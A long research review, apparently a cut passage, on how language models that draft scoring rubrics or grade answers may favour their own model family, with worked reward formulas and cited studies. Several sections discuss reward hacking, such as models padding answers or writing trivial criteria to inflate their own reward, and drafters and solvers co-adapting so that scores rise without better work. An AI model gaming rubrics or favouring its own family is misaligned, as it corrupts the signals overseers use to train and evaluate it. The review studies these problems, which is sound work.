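# Self-preference and preference leakage when language models write criteria for their own model family

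## How a model comes to write criteria for its own family

Self-preference is the tendency of a language model to score its own output higher than the quality of that output warrants. This matters in practice because developers use language models to test and train other language models, and the model that does the scoring often comes from the same developer as the model being scored. Models have also begun to write the scoring standards. For each question, one model drafts a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a model then checks answers against it. A preference for familiar kinds of answers could therefore affect which criteria the rubric contains as well as how answers are scored.

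Rubrics entered training as a way to produce the numerical rewards that reinforcement learning requires. The model receives a reward for each answer it produces and shifts towards the kind of answer that earned more. A program can compute the reward for a sum, or for code that must pass tests. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits such rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning, but notes that they confine the method to fields where a program can check the result. That excludes medical advice, long reports and fiction. The older remedy was a reward model, a network that learns from many human choices between two answers. Wolfe objects that such a network combines every aspect of quality into one preference and can learn to reward incidental features such as length or formatting. A rubric splits the judgement into parts that a reader can inspect. The survey *From Holistic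 Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as "a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs".

### One pipeline, step by step

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on medical and scientific questions. One prompt describes a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the prudent first dose is about 150 mEq. The drafter, OpenAI's GPT-4o, turns the reference answer into a rubric, labelling each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The model in training then writes sixteen answers to the prompt, and a grader, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, scores each one against the rubric.

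In the version of the method with explicit weights, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *k* the number of criteria. The weight of criterion *j* is *w<sub>j</sub>*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same formula and points out that the grader can judge each criterion in a separate call or all of them at once.

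The bicarbonate rubric's two essential criteria are applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq. Its three important criteria are explaining why the first dose is only partial, showing the arithmetic, and using the patient's weight and blood values. Mentioning the base deficit is optional, and prescribing the full amount without warning about overcorrection is a pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9, so the weights here add up to 5.3. An answer that does everything except show the arithmetic and mention the base deficit earns 4.3 points, including 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall, so its reward is 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. Showing the arithmetic would raise it to 0.94. The arithmetic accounts for 13 per cent of the reward because the drafter listed it and called it important, though a doctor might think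 it irrelevant to the advice. An answer that argued well for a different first dose would lose 19 per cent because the drafter took the 150 from the reference answer.

Negative criteria need their own scoring convention. For training, Gunjal and colleagues phrased pitfalls as errors avoided, so an answer earns the weight only if it avoids the error. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), the grader reports whether the pitfall is present, and the software records a present pitfall as 0 and an absent one as 1, which gives the same result. In *MetaRubric* (2026), negative criteria carry negative points and "met" means that the bad behaviour occurred, so an error subtracts points and its absence adds none. Before any rescaling, the gap between an answer with the error and one without it is the same under all three schemes. Mixing the schemes in a rubric causes scoring errors. The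 two sample rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues printed both give the pitfall a weight of −1, but the bicarbonate pitfall describes the error, while the one in a chemistry rubric describes avoiding it. A program that applied the printed sign to both would subtract a point from a chemistry answer that avoided the error.

The last step is to update the model. Gunjal and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for the group of answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. A criterion that all sixteen answers meet therefore doesn't affect the model, however heavy its weight. The model can learn from a rubric without seeing it. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the model being trained gets only the question, while the grader also gets the rubric and its source passage.

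### Roles and families

Each reward involves the writer of the reference answer, the drafter, the grader, the trained model, and a human overseer who sets the rules and may inspect the results. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as the versions and sizes of GPT, Claude, Gemini or Qwen. In the bicarbonate case, GPT models were the drafter and grader, and the trained model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Human oversight was limited. Gunjal and colleagues wrote four principles for good rubrics and set a weight for each label, then used the drafted rubrics directly in training.

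Cost explains much of why models are used to write criteria. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, while GPT-4o produced about 155,000 for the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues alone. Machine-written criteria also looked no worse in use when they were drafted from reference answers. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8 per cent, and one trained with rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini had drafted from reference answers scored 35.9. Without reference answers the score fell to 32.0, so whoever writes those answers matters more than the pipeline diagram suggests.

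The drafter and grader often share a family because a laboratory builds them as a pair. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, made both from Qwen3-8B and trained them in turn, rewarding each when the grader's choice between two answers matched the preference recorded in the data. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the drafter and grader both start from Qwen3.5-4B, and the model they train, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is also in the Qwen family. The family is harder to define in that system because the drafter and grader learned their work by imitating rubrics and verdicts from another developer's model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

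The model that grades answers during training may also grade the final test. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade both the training answers and the finished models' answers on HealthBench. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, so the test was a check on the model that drafted the training rubrics, but not on the grader. *Autorubric* (2026) also used one Gemini model for training and evaluation, then added a GPT model as a second grader on 81 prompts. The trained model averaged 0.795 with both graders, but the untrained model scored higher with GPT (0.772) than with Gemini, so the apparent gain from training shrank. Because the GPT model graded newly generated answers, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the grader.

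### Grading formats and kinds of bias

Graders work in three formats. In pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In direct scoring, it gives a single answer a mark, say from 1 to 10. In criterion-by-criterion grading, the format in the formula above, it answers a separate yes-or-no question for each line of the rubric, and a program adds up the results. Chen and colleagues use "atomic" for rubrics made of yes-or-no questions and "analytic" for rubrics that score several dimensions of quality separately.

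A rubric can accompany any of these formats. When Xu and colleagues use their grader to train a further model, it follows a drafted rubric to compare each new answer with a baseline answer from the same model. It compares each pair twice, in both orders, because graders can favour an answer for its position. The reward is the share of the two comparisons that the new answer wins. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a direct score, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and returns one mark. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, and on HealthBench it beat a direct score without a rubric by up to 31 per cent in relative terms. But the grader doesn't have to follow the drafter's weights for items such as the arithmetic and the dose, so it is hard to tell how much of any bias in the scores comes from the drafter and how much from the grader.

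Self-preference, which Wolfe lists as self-enhancement bias, is a model's tendency to favour its own output. Family preference is the same bias toward the output of related models, as when one GPT model overrates another's answers. Preference leakage occurs when a grader inflates the scores of a model trained on data from a generator related to the grader. The trained model may belong to a different family and have picked up the generator's style from the data. All these terms describe a fault in grading. They do not cover the case in which a model that writes criteria builds its own preferences into them and an impartial grader applies them.

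### Current practice

In its 2025 announcement of K2, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, describes a "self-judging mechanism" in which the model acts as its own critic and gives rubric-based feedback on tasks without a checkable answer. The critic ranks K2's answers by comparing them in pairs. Its rubrics include standing ones for the assistant's general conduct and others that human annotators wrote for particular instructions, so K2 is a clear case of a model grading itself, but not of one setting its own standards. Moonshot also kept retraining the critic on tasks with checkable answers to ground its judgements on tasks without them.

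*Kimi K2.5* (2026) extends the method to coding, search and other agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. It uses several alternative rubrics to guard against reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without the improvement the reward was meant to measure. The reward section does not say who or what wrote these rubrics, but it does say that K2 checks the answers to synthetic visual puzzles. Moonshot also built K2.5 starting from the weights of a late K2 checkpoint, and took some of the example answers for its earlier training from K2. Moonshot released a further successor, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), in July 2026.

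DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, takes a similar approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields, each trained with reward models fitted to specific success criteria. According to jianyuh's notes on the system, *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), the model being trained serves as its own reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. The accounts from Moonshot and DeepSeek are good evidence that models grade output from their own family, but the clearest descriptions of models drafting criteria for their own family come from research systems.

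In a self-evolving rubric system, the criteria change along with the model. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba, used a single Qwen3 model both to answer questions and to write criteria for the answers. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, reads them, and drafts four candidate sets of criteria to supplement a fixed base rubric. A copy of the model, frozen before this training began, removes criteria that are wrong, unsupported or redundant. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B grades the answers. The Qwen3 model is rewarded for writing criteria that pass the screening and distinguish between the eight answers, and for writing sets whose scores agree with those of the other sets.

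With a Claude model as examiner, the smaller of the two Qwen3 models trained with the method scored 45.1 on HealthBench. The best matched alternative, in which a separate Qwen3 model of the same size wrote the evolving rubrics without being trained to do so, scored 39.5. Guan and colleagues chose an examiner from a third family to make the final scores less dependent on the training scores. That protects the result against a biased grader but does less about a biased drafter, since the drafter, screener and trained model all descend from one Qwen3 checkpoint. One model also writes all four drafts, so agreement among them cannot expose a preference they share.

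*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes a way to train language models without human annotation or a stronger teacher model. The method rewards the drafter of the criteria when they lead a small frozen grader to correctly rank two answers from the model in training. The resulting models averaged 69.5 across twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7 with rubrics from GPT-4.1, so developers may have performance as well as cost reasons to keep drafting in-house.

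Designers of such systems know that a model writing its own criteria can make them easy to meet. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model drafts a rubric, answers the question, and earns part of its reward for meeting its own criteria. The paper warns that the model could collect this reward by listing a few trivial criteria, so another part of the reward depends on a rubric from an outside dataset. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) identifies a subtler danger when the drafter and solver share parameters. If both learn from the final task reward, they can adapt to each other so that rubric scores rise without the work improving. The paper therefore trains the drafter on whether its rubric ranks verified successes above verified failures. This works for subtasks with verifiable outcomes, but medical advice and fiction, the kind of work for which developers turned to rubrics, seldom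 have such outcomes.

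## Three views of the risk

Researchers disagree about how much harm results when a model writes the criteria for its own family. Some think shared lineage biases the result, because the same preferences shape the answers, the criteria and the scores. Others reply that much of the reported self-preference reflects better answers or measurement error, and that explicit criteria largely prevent the rest. A third group thinks a rubric's omissions matter more than which model wrote it, because models from every family miss similar things. Few researchers fully hold any one of these views. Most of the evidence comes from related cases, such as models that write test questions or apply criteria that people wrote.

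### Shared lineage contaminates the signal

The contamination argument starts from the idea that a test should be independent of what it tests. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, point out that developers often use the same few leading models to generate training data and to grade the models trained on it. They compare the result to data leakage, where test questions turn up in the training data and inflate the score. In preference leakage, the generator's habits of style, formatting and wording carry over.

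Li and colleagues count a generator and a grader as related if they are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family. Descent includes training on another model's output. Models from different companies can therefore be related, and outsiders may not know it because developers seldom disclose their training data. Li and colleagues expect models in the same family to have correlated preferences because such models usually share an architecture and much of their training data.

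A grader can favour answers from related models without recognising them. The graders in these experiments were poor at recognising answers from models trained on their own data, but most still favoured those answers. A small classifier built for the purpose could tell the trained models apart, so the inherited traits were present in the text and would remain if the models' names were removed. However, the effect hardly appeared when Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3.

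Their generator wrote training answers rather than criteria, but the argument extends to a model that drafts criteria. In the bicarbonate rubric, showing the arithmetic was worth 13 per cent of the reward. Suppose GPT models habitually show their working, while another family's models give the dose and explain the risks. A GPT drafter that lists the arithmetic as important would then favour other GPT models. A reviewer might not object, because the criterion is defensible, and a grader from outside the GPT family would reproduce the advantage by applying the criterion faithfully.

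The closest evidence that writing a test gives a model an advantage comes from *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, in which Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google (2025) had models write passages, translate them and grade the translations. They argue that a model translates its own passages better than its rivals do, because it wrote them in its own characteristic patterns, and that it compounds this advantage by overrating its own translations. Some advantage remained when a separate scoring program replaced the model as grader. If writing criteria gives a model the same kind of advantage as writing passages, a neutral grader would not be enough to make a same-family rubric fair.

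Xu and colleagues trace the bias mainly to languages in which models write repetitively, such as Bemba and Aymara, and report almost none for chat prompts in English and Korean. In their figures, however, GPT-4.1 was about as biased in English as in Bemba. They also defend letting leading models write and grade tests for much weaker ones, arguing that a large difference in quality outweighs the bias.

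In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that many graders favoured their own answers even on criteria that a program could check. They conclude that better rubrics alone will not fix the problem. They also worry about training, because when a model's own judgements supply the reward, training can fit the model to its preferences instead of to the task. They expect this to speed up reward hacking, so that training stalls and degrades sooner. They are especially concerned about specialised tasks that only one system can both solve and grade, where developers would have no outside grader.

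That is a forecast, because they did not train any models. Their graders also applied criteria from people or existing software tests, so the study supports the part of the contamination argument about grading but does not test the part about drafting.

### Much of the favour is quality or noise

A model that prefers its own answers may be right to do so, because they may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined self-preference in mathematics, factual questions and code, where correctness does not depend on a grader's opinion. Stronger models gave better answers and preferred their own more often, and this preference was usually justified. Chen and colleagues call such preference legitimate, and call self-preference harmful only when a model chooses its own wrong answer over a right one. Likewise, if a model family scores highest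 under a rubric drafted by one of its own models, its answers may be better. If they are, a developer who adjusted the scores to remove the family's lead would make the reward less accurate.

Chen and colleagues support only part of the sceptical case, though. Harmful self-preference persisted in their experiments, and stronger models were more prone to it on the questions they got wrong. They also expect the pattern to extend to subjective tasks, which usually have no answer key that would reveal the error.

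Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, question how much of the harmful remainder, where a grader picks its own wrong answer, is favouritism. A model that got a question wrong is probably also a poor judge of other answers to it, and may pick its own because it can't tell which is right. They therefore replace the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and see how often the grader picks that one. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. If a grader chose its own wrong answers 50 per cent of the time and another model's 45 per cent of the time, its self-preference would be 5 percentage points.

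Most of the self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined disappeared under this control, but some remained, and they write that their paper "does not dispute the existence of self-preference". If the errors instead come from a grader's inability to judge the question, the developer needs a more capable grader, and one from another family may be no better. When the concern is preference for a model family, the control needs care because a substitute answer from a sibling of the grader would lead the subtraction to remove family preference along with the noise.

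*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) argues that explicit criteria limit any remaining self-preference. Without a scoring standard, a grader's abilities and tastes affect the score because it has to work out for itself what a good answer would be, rather than just compare the answer with the standard. Lin had GPT and Claude models grade their own and each other's answers to Taiwanese exam questions, and found no sign that either favoured its own family. The study used only one answering model per family, and Lin cautions that the result does not rule out the bias in general.

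The exam results are less reassuring about drafting. The official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubrics' effect, since Lin found no measurable change after removing the detailed criteria but keeping that answer. A GPT model had extracted the rubrics from published exams, so the examiners had already decided what deserved marks, but a model that writes criteria for medical advice or fiction has to decide that itself. If graders then apply the rubric faithfully, any bias in it carries over fully to the score.

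Other evidence conflicts with the claim that explicit criteria limit the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models that ranked medical answers favoured their own about as much with five explicit criteria as with none. Pombal and colleagues also found favouritism under objective criteria. These results may differ from Lin's because the graders had different tasks. Most of Lin's questions came with an official answer, while Pombal and colleagues' graders sometimes had to judge whether a program would pass a given test. That criterion is explicit but hard to check by reading the program, so a grader's preference can still affect its judgement.

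### What the criteria omit matters more than who wrote them

A model with no preference for its own family could still write a rubric that rewards bad answers. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that models leave out requirements that a person would take for granted. In one of their examples, a user requests code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB's query language in all cases. The human rubric requires the answer to state that covering all cases is unrealistic and to define which cases it covers. The model-written rubric requires particular software libraries and design patterns. Using the model-written rubric, the grader rejected an honest partial solution and accepted one that claimed to handle every case.

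Another user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3 per cent scores higher.

Zhang and colleagues also had graders from several developers use human criteria instead of ones they had drafted themselves. Each grader's agreement with human preferences rose by a similar amount, and generating more model-written criteria did little to close the gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is specifying what matters. On this view, a developer who replaced a GPT drafter with a Gemini or Qwen one would still get an incomplete rubric.

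They do think authorship matters, but they distinguish between people and models. They did not test whether a drafter's omissions help its own family. Their benchmark also consists of deliberately hard cases, many with a worse answer that looks better, so the gap on ordinary prompts may be smaller. If two drafters each missed a different half of what people require, combining their criteria would help. An omission that all drafters share can still favour one family. For example, if no rubric penalises padding, the family whose models pad the most benefits.

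In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) explain why omissions would grow more harmful in training. They observe that it is easy to list what an answer should contain, such as facts, warnings and headings, but much harder to list every way it could be misleading, bloated or off the point. A model in training can therefore raise its reward by adding material.

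In their medical experiment, graders from three model families preferred the trained model's answers when they applied the rubric, but the untrained model's answers when they judged overall quality without it. The same graders gave both verdicts, so one grader's favouritism does not easily explain the reversal. Model graders' known preference for longer answers does not easily explain it either, because the trained model's answers were longer. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics had a similar but milder imbalance, so the problem is not limited to rubrics written by models.

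Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the grader plays a part. When a weak grader supplied the reward, all three stronger graders rejected many of the newly credited criteria. The researchers describe their evidence on omissions as correlational and accept that their graders may share some failings. They did not vary the drafter while holding everything else fixed, so their results cannot show that the drafter's model family is unimportant.

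### Where the views part

The positions are partly compatible, since a rubric can favour one model family and also omit things that every family omits. They differ on five questions.

1. How much favour remains at equal quality? Chen and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues agree that some does, but their controls remove very different amounts of it. Both studies also concern a model's preference for its own answers, which may be stronger than its preference for a sibling's.

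2. Do rubrics contain that favour? Lin's results suggest that they can when the grader has an official answer to compare with. Pombal and colleagues show that objective criteria are not always enough.

3. Does authorship alone matter? To find out, a researcher would keep the answers and the grader fixed and change only the drafter. The drafter effect is the resulting change in the score gap between two families' answers. If GPT answers led Claude answers by 4 points under a GPT rubric and by 1 point under a Claude rubric, the effect would be 3 points. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) looked for something similar in test questions and found no consistent advantage for the family that wrote them. But it compared different families' accuracy on each test, so a difference in ability could hide an effect of authorship or look like one.

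4. Does training pass the favour on, or enlarge it? Li and colleagues found that it passes through training data, while Pombal and colleagues predict that rewards will amplify it. There is a reason to doubt the prediction in its simplest form: under GRPO, a preference can steer training only if some of the model's answers satisfy it better than others.

5. Are other families independent? Developers train on overlapping data and sometimes on each other's models' output, so a drafter or grader from elsewhere may share the faults it is supposed to catch. If families differ enough, a mixed group of drafters could correct both favouritism and omissions. If they have the same blind spots, a mixed group could agree on a bad rubric, and a developer would need people or real outcomes to reveal the mistake.

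## How a drafter's preferences enter a rubric

A rubric can favour one model family even if every criterion is reasonable and the grader applies them correctly. Suppose a good answer to a question about a medicine must state the dose and how often to take it. Answer X, from family A, states both under headings and adds caveats. Answer Y, from family B, states both in a single sentence. A model from each family then drafts a ten-point rubric for the question.

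| Criterion | Points in A's rubric | Points in B's rubric | Answers that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the dose | 3 | 3 | X and Y |
| States how often to take it | 3 | 3 | X and Y |
| Uses headings | 2 | none | X |
| Includes caveats | 2 | none | X |
| Answers in the first sentence | none | 2 | Y |
| Adds nothing extra | none | 2 | Y |

Under A's rubric, X earns all ten points and Y earns six, so X scores 1.0 and Y scores 0.6. Under B's rubric, X scores 0.6 and Y scores 1.0. The grader makes all sixteen judgements correctly.

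The drafter effect measures this reversal as a difference of differences:

$$D=\big[s_A(X)-s_A(Y)\big]-\big[s_B(X)-s_B(Y)\big]$$

Here *s<sub>A</sub>*(X) is the score of X under A's rubric, and the other terms follow the same pattern. X leads by 0.4 under A's rubric and trails by 0.4 under B's, so the effect is 0.8. A positive value means each family's answer does better against the other family's answer when its own family writes the rubric.

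The subtraction removes any difference in quality that both rubrics weight equally. If Y left out the dose, it would lose 0.3 under either rubric and the effect would still be 0.8. But the subtraction also removes any preference that the two drafters share. If both gave headings the same weight, both would favour X on that point and the effect would not show it. A model that drafts a rubric twice will also rarely write the same one, so a researcher needs many prompts, and several drafts from each model, to tell a family's consistent preferences from chance variation.

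*GenRubric* (2026) came close to this design. It scored eight models' answers to 700 questions under rubrics from several drafters, then compared the resulting rankings with those from expert-written rubrics. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both answerers and drafters, so the same scores could reveal a drafter effect. But agreement with experts doesn't measure that effect, because a drafter can disagree with experts without favouring models from its own family, or agree well overall while raising them one place in the rankings.

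### Routes into the rubric

The tilt in the example comes entirely from what each drafter lists and omits. That drafters list what their relatives habitually do is an inference, but there is stronger evidence that models list different criteria from people. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, five rubric-writing systems recovered between 26 and 54 per cent of the criteria human annotators wrote for the same prompts. Between 54 and 76 per cent of the systems' own criteria matched nothing on the human lists. The gap mattered most for safety prompts, where Gemini 3 Flash's choices matched human preferences 25 per cent of the time with its own rubrics and 91 per cent of the time with human ones, which spelled out when a model should refuse.

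Many model-written criteria are too general to favour any model family. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models default to qualities such as clarity and completeness, which hold for most answers. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics drafted without examples lacked the clinical detail of human ones. A criterion can favour one family only if the two families meet it at different rates, as they do with headings. Such criteria can outweigh correctness. In an example from *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the right answer to a question is "Canberra", but the rubric also contains two needless criteria about style. With equal weights, a wrong answer that meets both style criteria beats a right answer that meets neither, by two points to one.

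The choice of criteria can also determine which group of writers scores higher. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), readers applied a Korean writing rubric to essays by students and by language models. The models' essays earned more points on average for formal features and organisation, while the students' essays had the highest or joint-highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing. The models' lead would have been wider with more criteria about form and narrower with more about creativity. Readers agreed only weakly about creativity and phrasing, so a drafter who wanted reliable scores would have a legitimate reason to leave those qualities out.

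Models also seem to differ in the criteria they list. According to the survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues, a study called GER-Eval found that each model wrote consistent rubrics, but that rubrics differed between models. The choice of drafter can affect a rubric only if models differ in some such way, but the differences need not favour the drafter's own family.

Wording can tilt a rubric even when its list of criteria looks neutral. Both X and Y meet "states the dose", but only X meets "sets out the dose under its own heading". A drafter might naturally choose the second wording if other models in its family write that way. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat one grader with two rubrics as two different measuring instruments. They also tested how much scores changed when criteria were reworded without changing their meaning. Of the six sources of rubrics they compared,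 the most stable had a rank correlation of 0.70 between the scores before and after rewording, where 1 would mean an identical order. These results show that wording affects scores, but it is an inference that drafters choose wording that suits their own model family.

Vague wording can also let in a family preference, even if the drafter had none, because it leaves more of the decision to the grader. *RubricArmor* (2026) includes an example of a criterion so loosely specified that an incorrect answer passes. Roy and colleagues describe a rubric that asks for answers to be helpful, factual and clear. A grader using it might give a high mark to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30.

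Two drafters could agree on the criteria and their wording but disagree about the weights. Suppose both give 3 points to each fact, but A's drafter gives 3 to caveats and 1 to directness, while B's does the opposite. X then scores 0.9 and Y 0.7 under A's rubric, and the reverse under B's, for a drafter effect of 0.4. Drafters often have this much freedom. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the drafter labels each criterion critical, major or minor, worth 5, 3 and 1 points respectively. Moving "includes caveats" from minor to critical would multiply its weight by five. That models use this freedom in ways that favour their own family is again an inference.

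A preference can also enter through the reference answer. If family A supplies that answer and it advises taking the medicine with food, the drafter may add the criterion "advises taking it with food". Other answers from family A are more likely to contain the same advice. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) test how well AI systems research a question on the web and write a long report, and one family has several of these roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the criteria, sets the weights and grades each report alongside a reference report from Google's Gemini-based research product. Du and colleagues averaged the weights for the main dimensions of quality over several trials, which reduces random variation but not a preference that recurs in every trial.

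Gemini's research product came first in the original results with 48.9, ahead of OpenAI's with 47.0. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) blame the lead on the Gemini-written criteria and references, and say that Gemini reached over 97 per cent of the maximum score of 50. But the score is the report's mark divided by the sum of its own mark and the reference's, times 100, so 50 means that the two marks are equal and is not the maximum. Even if the grading is fair, a Gemini report should score close to 50 against another Gemini report. It would be evidence of bias if rival reports fell further behind than human readers thought they should.

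Du and colleagues compared the scores with experts' marks and reported a strong correlation. But they compared only four systems, and four averages could correlate strongly with the experts' marks even if one system had a two-point advantage. Nobody in this dispute changed only the drafter, so the Gemini case is a plausible example of the reference route but doesn't measure its effect. Preferences can still enter through the reference reports when the grader is replaced. For a run in September 2026, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) used GPT-5.5 as the grader but kept the reference reports that Gemini had written in April 2025.

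A drafter can also derive criteria from several strong answers instead of a single reference. If five answers from family A all end by saying when to call a doctor, the drafter may write the criterion "ends by saying when to call a doctor". Tkachenko and colleagues give their drafter example answers from only the stronger of two models. Sun and colleagues say the rubrics from a similar method "inherit the coverage and biases" of the models that supplied the answers, which is reasonable given how the method works, but they did not measure it. The source of the answers matters even when several families draft together, as in RubricHub, which pools models' criteria and compares high-quality answers.

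Bias can enter a rubric one last time when software filters the draft. Tkachenko and colleagues calculate a criterion's "strong–weak edge", which is the share of the stronger model's answers that meet it minus the share of the weaker model's that do. They remove criteria with an edge below −0.10, reasoning that a criterion weaker answers meet more often probably rewards the wrong thing. Their system uses five answers from the stronger model and three from the weaker one. For example, the stronger model might be from family A and the weaker one from family B. If two of A's five answers and all three of B's meet "answers in the first sentence", the edge is 0.40 − 1.00 = −0.60, and the filter deletes a criterion that may be sound. If all five of A's answers and one of B's use headings, the edge for a criterion that rewards headings is 0.67, and the filter keeps it.

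Taking both models from one family, as in their example of GPT-6 and GPT-4, avoids that comparison, but the filter then doesn't remove habits that both models share. Such a habit has an edge of zero, so it passes the threshold, and a family without it loses points. This bias is also inferred, and the filter has benefits. Rubricon's rubrics ranked answers 9 per cent more consistently with expert-written rubrics than those from the best competing method. A filter can bring a rubric closer to expert judgement on average and still favour the family that supplied the strong answers.

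Roy and colleagues instead filter by human preference, keeping a criterion only if the answers people preferred score higher on it often enough. They note that a length criterion can score the two answers differently in many pairs, yet favor the preferred answer only about half the time. A strong–weak filter would keep that criterion if the stronger model wrote longer answers.

### Separating the drafter from the grader

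Grader bias is the change in a score gap when only the grader changes. Writers often confuse it with the effect of the drafter. *Xpertbench* (2026), for example, warns of "self-enhancement bias" when models are graded against AI-written criteria, but defines it as a judge's preference for familiar style. A judge could show that bias even when humans wrote the criteria, and an unbiased judge could still apply AI-written criteria that favour one model family.

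A researcher needs all four combinations of drafter and grader to separate the two effects. Suppose that B's grader makes no mistakes, while A's grader is so used to caveats that it wrongly marks X as meeting the criterion "adds nothing extra". Under B's rubric, A's grader then gives X a score of 0.8 instead of 0.6. The table shows X's lead over Y for each combination.

| | Grader from A | Grader from B |
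|---|---|---|
| A's rubric | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B's rubric | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Grader bias is 0.2 under B's rubric and zero under A's, because X already has full marks there. The drafter effect is 0.8 with B's grader and 0.6 with A's. The 0.2 difference is the interaction, the amount by which the drafter's effect depends on who grades. A developer who compared only an all-A system with an all-B system would see a total change of 0.8 and could not separate the drafter's effect from the grader's.

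The interaction between rubric and grader can also increase the bias. If A's rubric said "is well organised" instead of "uses headings", a neutral grader might pass both answers, while a grader from A might pass only X. Pombal and colleagues found that the kind of criterion affects how often graders give unearned credit. Criteria describing bad behaviour raised the odds, and some topics, such as communication and emergency referrals, raised them more. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, showed comparatively little bias. The drafter's choice of criteria therefore also affects how much room the grader has for favouritism.

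Grader bias can be large even when the rubric is not the cause. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, graders ranked their own family's medical answers 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than graders from other families did. Their rankings with and without the five criteria agreed on 91.5 per cent of pairs, so the criteria explain little of the preference. But the same five criteria applied to every question, and a detailed rubric for each question could have more influence.

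Self-preference can also be close to zero. In Lin's exam study, a GPT grader scored GPT answers 0.012 lower than Claude answers, and a Claude grader scored GPT answers 0.003 lower. The two gaps differ by only 0.009, in the direction opposite to self-preference.

*Play Favorites* (2025) presents a statistical method for estimating grader bias. It compares a grader's scores with reference scores for the same answers and counts any extra credit for the grader's own output, or its family's, as bias. But if the people supplying the reference scores followed A's rubric, they would also give X 1.0 and Y 0.6. The method would then detect no bias in the grader and count the drafter's preference as a difference in quality.

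### Which rubric is wrong

A drafter effect of 0.8 shows that the rubrics score the answers differently, but not which rubric is wrong. If the medicine is dangerous in combination with a common painkiller, the caveats in X may be what the user most needs, and B's rubric penalises them. If the user is a nurse checking a familiar dose, the caveats are unnecessary and B's rubric is better. Both rubrics could also be wrong, for instance if neither accounts for whether the patient is a child. Averaging the rubrics' scores would give X and Y 0.8 each, which would be a mistake if either answer is better.

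Models are poor at judging rubrics by reading them. Yang and colleagues had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks, then asked two other models to pick the better version of each rubric. When the models compared the rubrics themselves, they chose correctly less than half the time in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. Their accuracy rose to between 65 and 91 per cent when they compared answers written to satisfy each version.

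Yang and colleagues also test whether a criterion is necessary. They generate the best answer they can that violates the criterion, edit it just enough to comply, and ask a model whether it improved. For "uses headings", this would mean adding headings to a strong answer like Y. If the result is no better, the criterion should be removed. The test is useful because it allows for good answers that the drafter did not have in mind. But the model comparing the answers could share the drafter's taste. A model from family A might prefer Y with headings for the same reason that A's drafter listed them, so the final standard has to come from elsewhere, such as experts, users or the outcome for the patient.

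### Unintended and deliberate tilt

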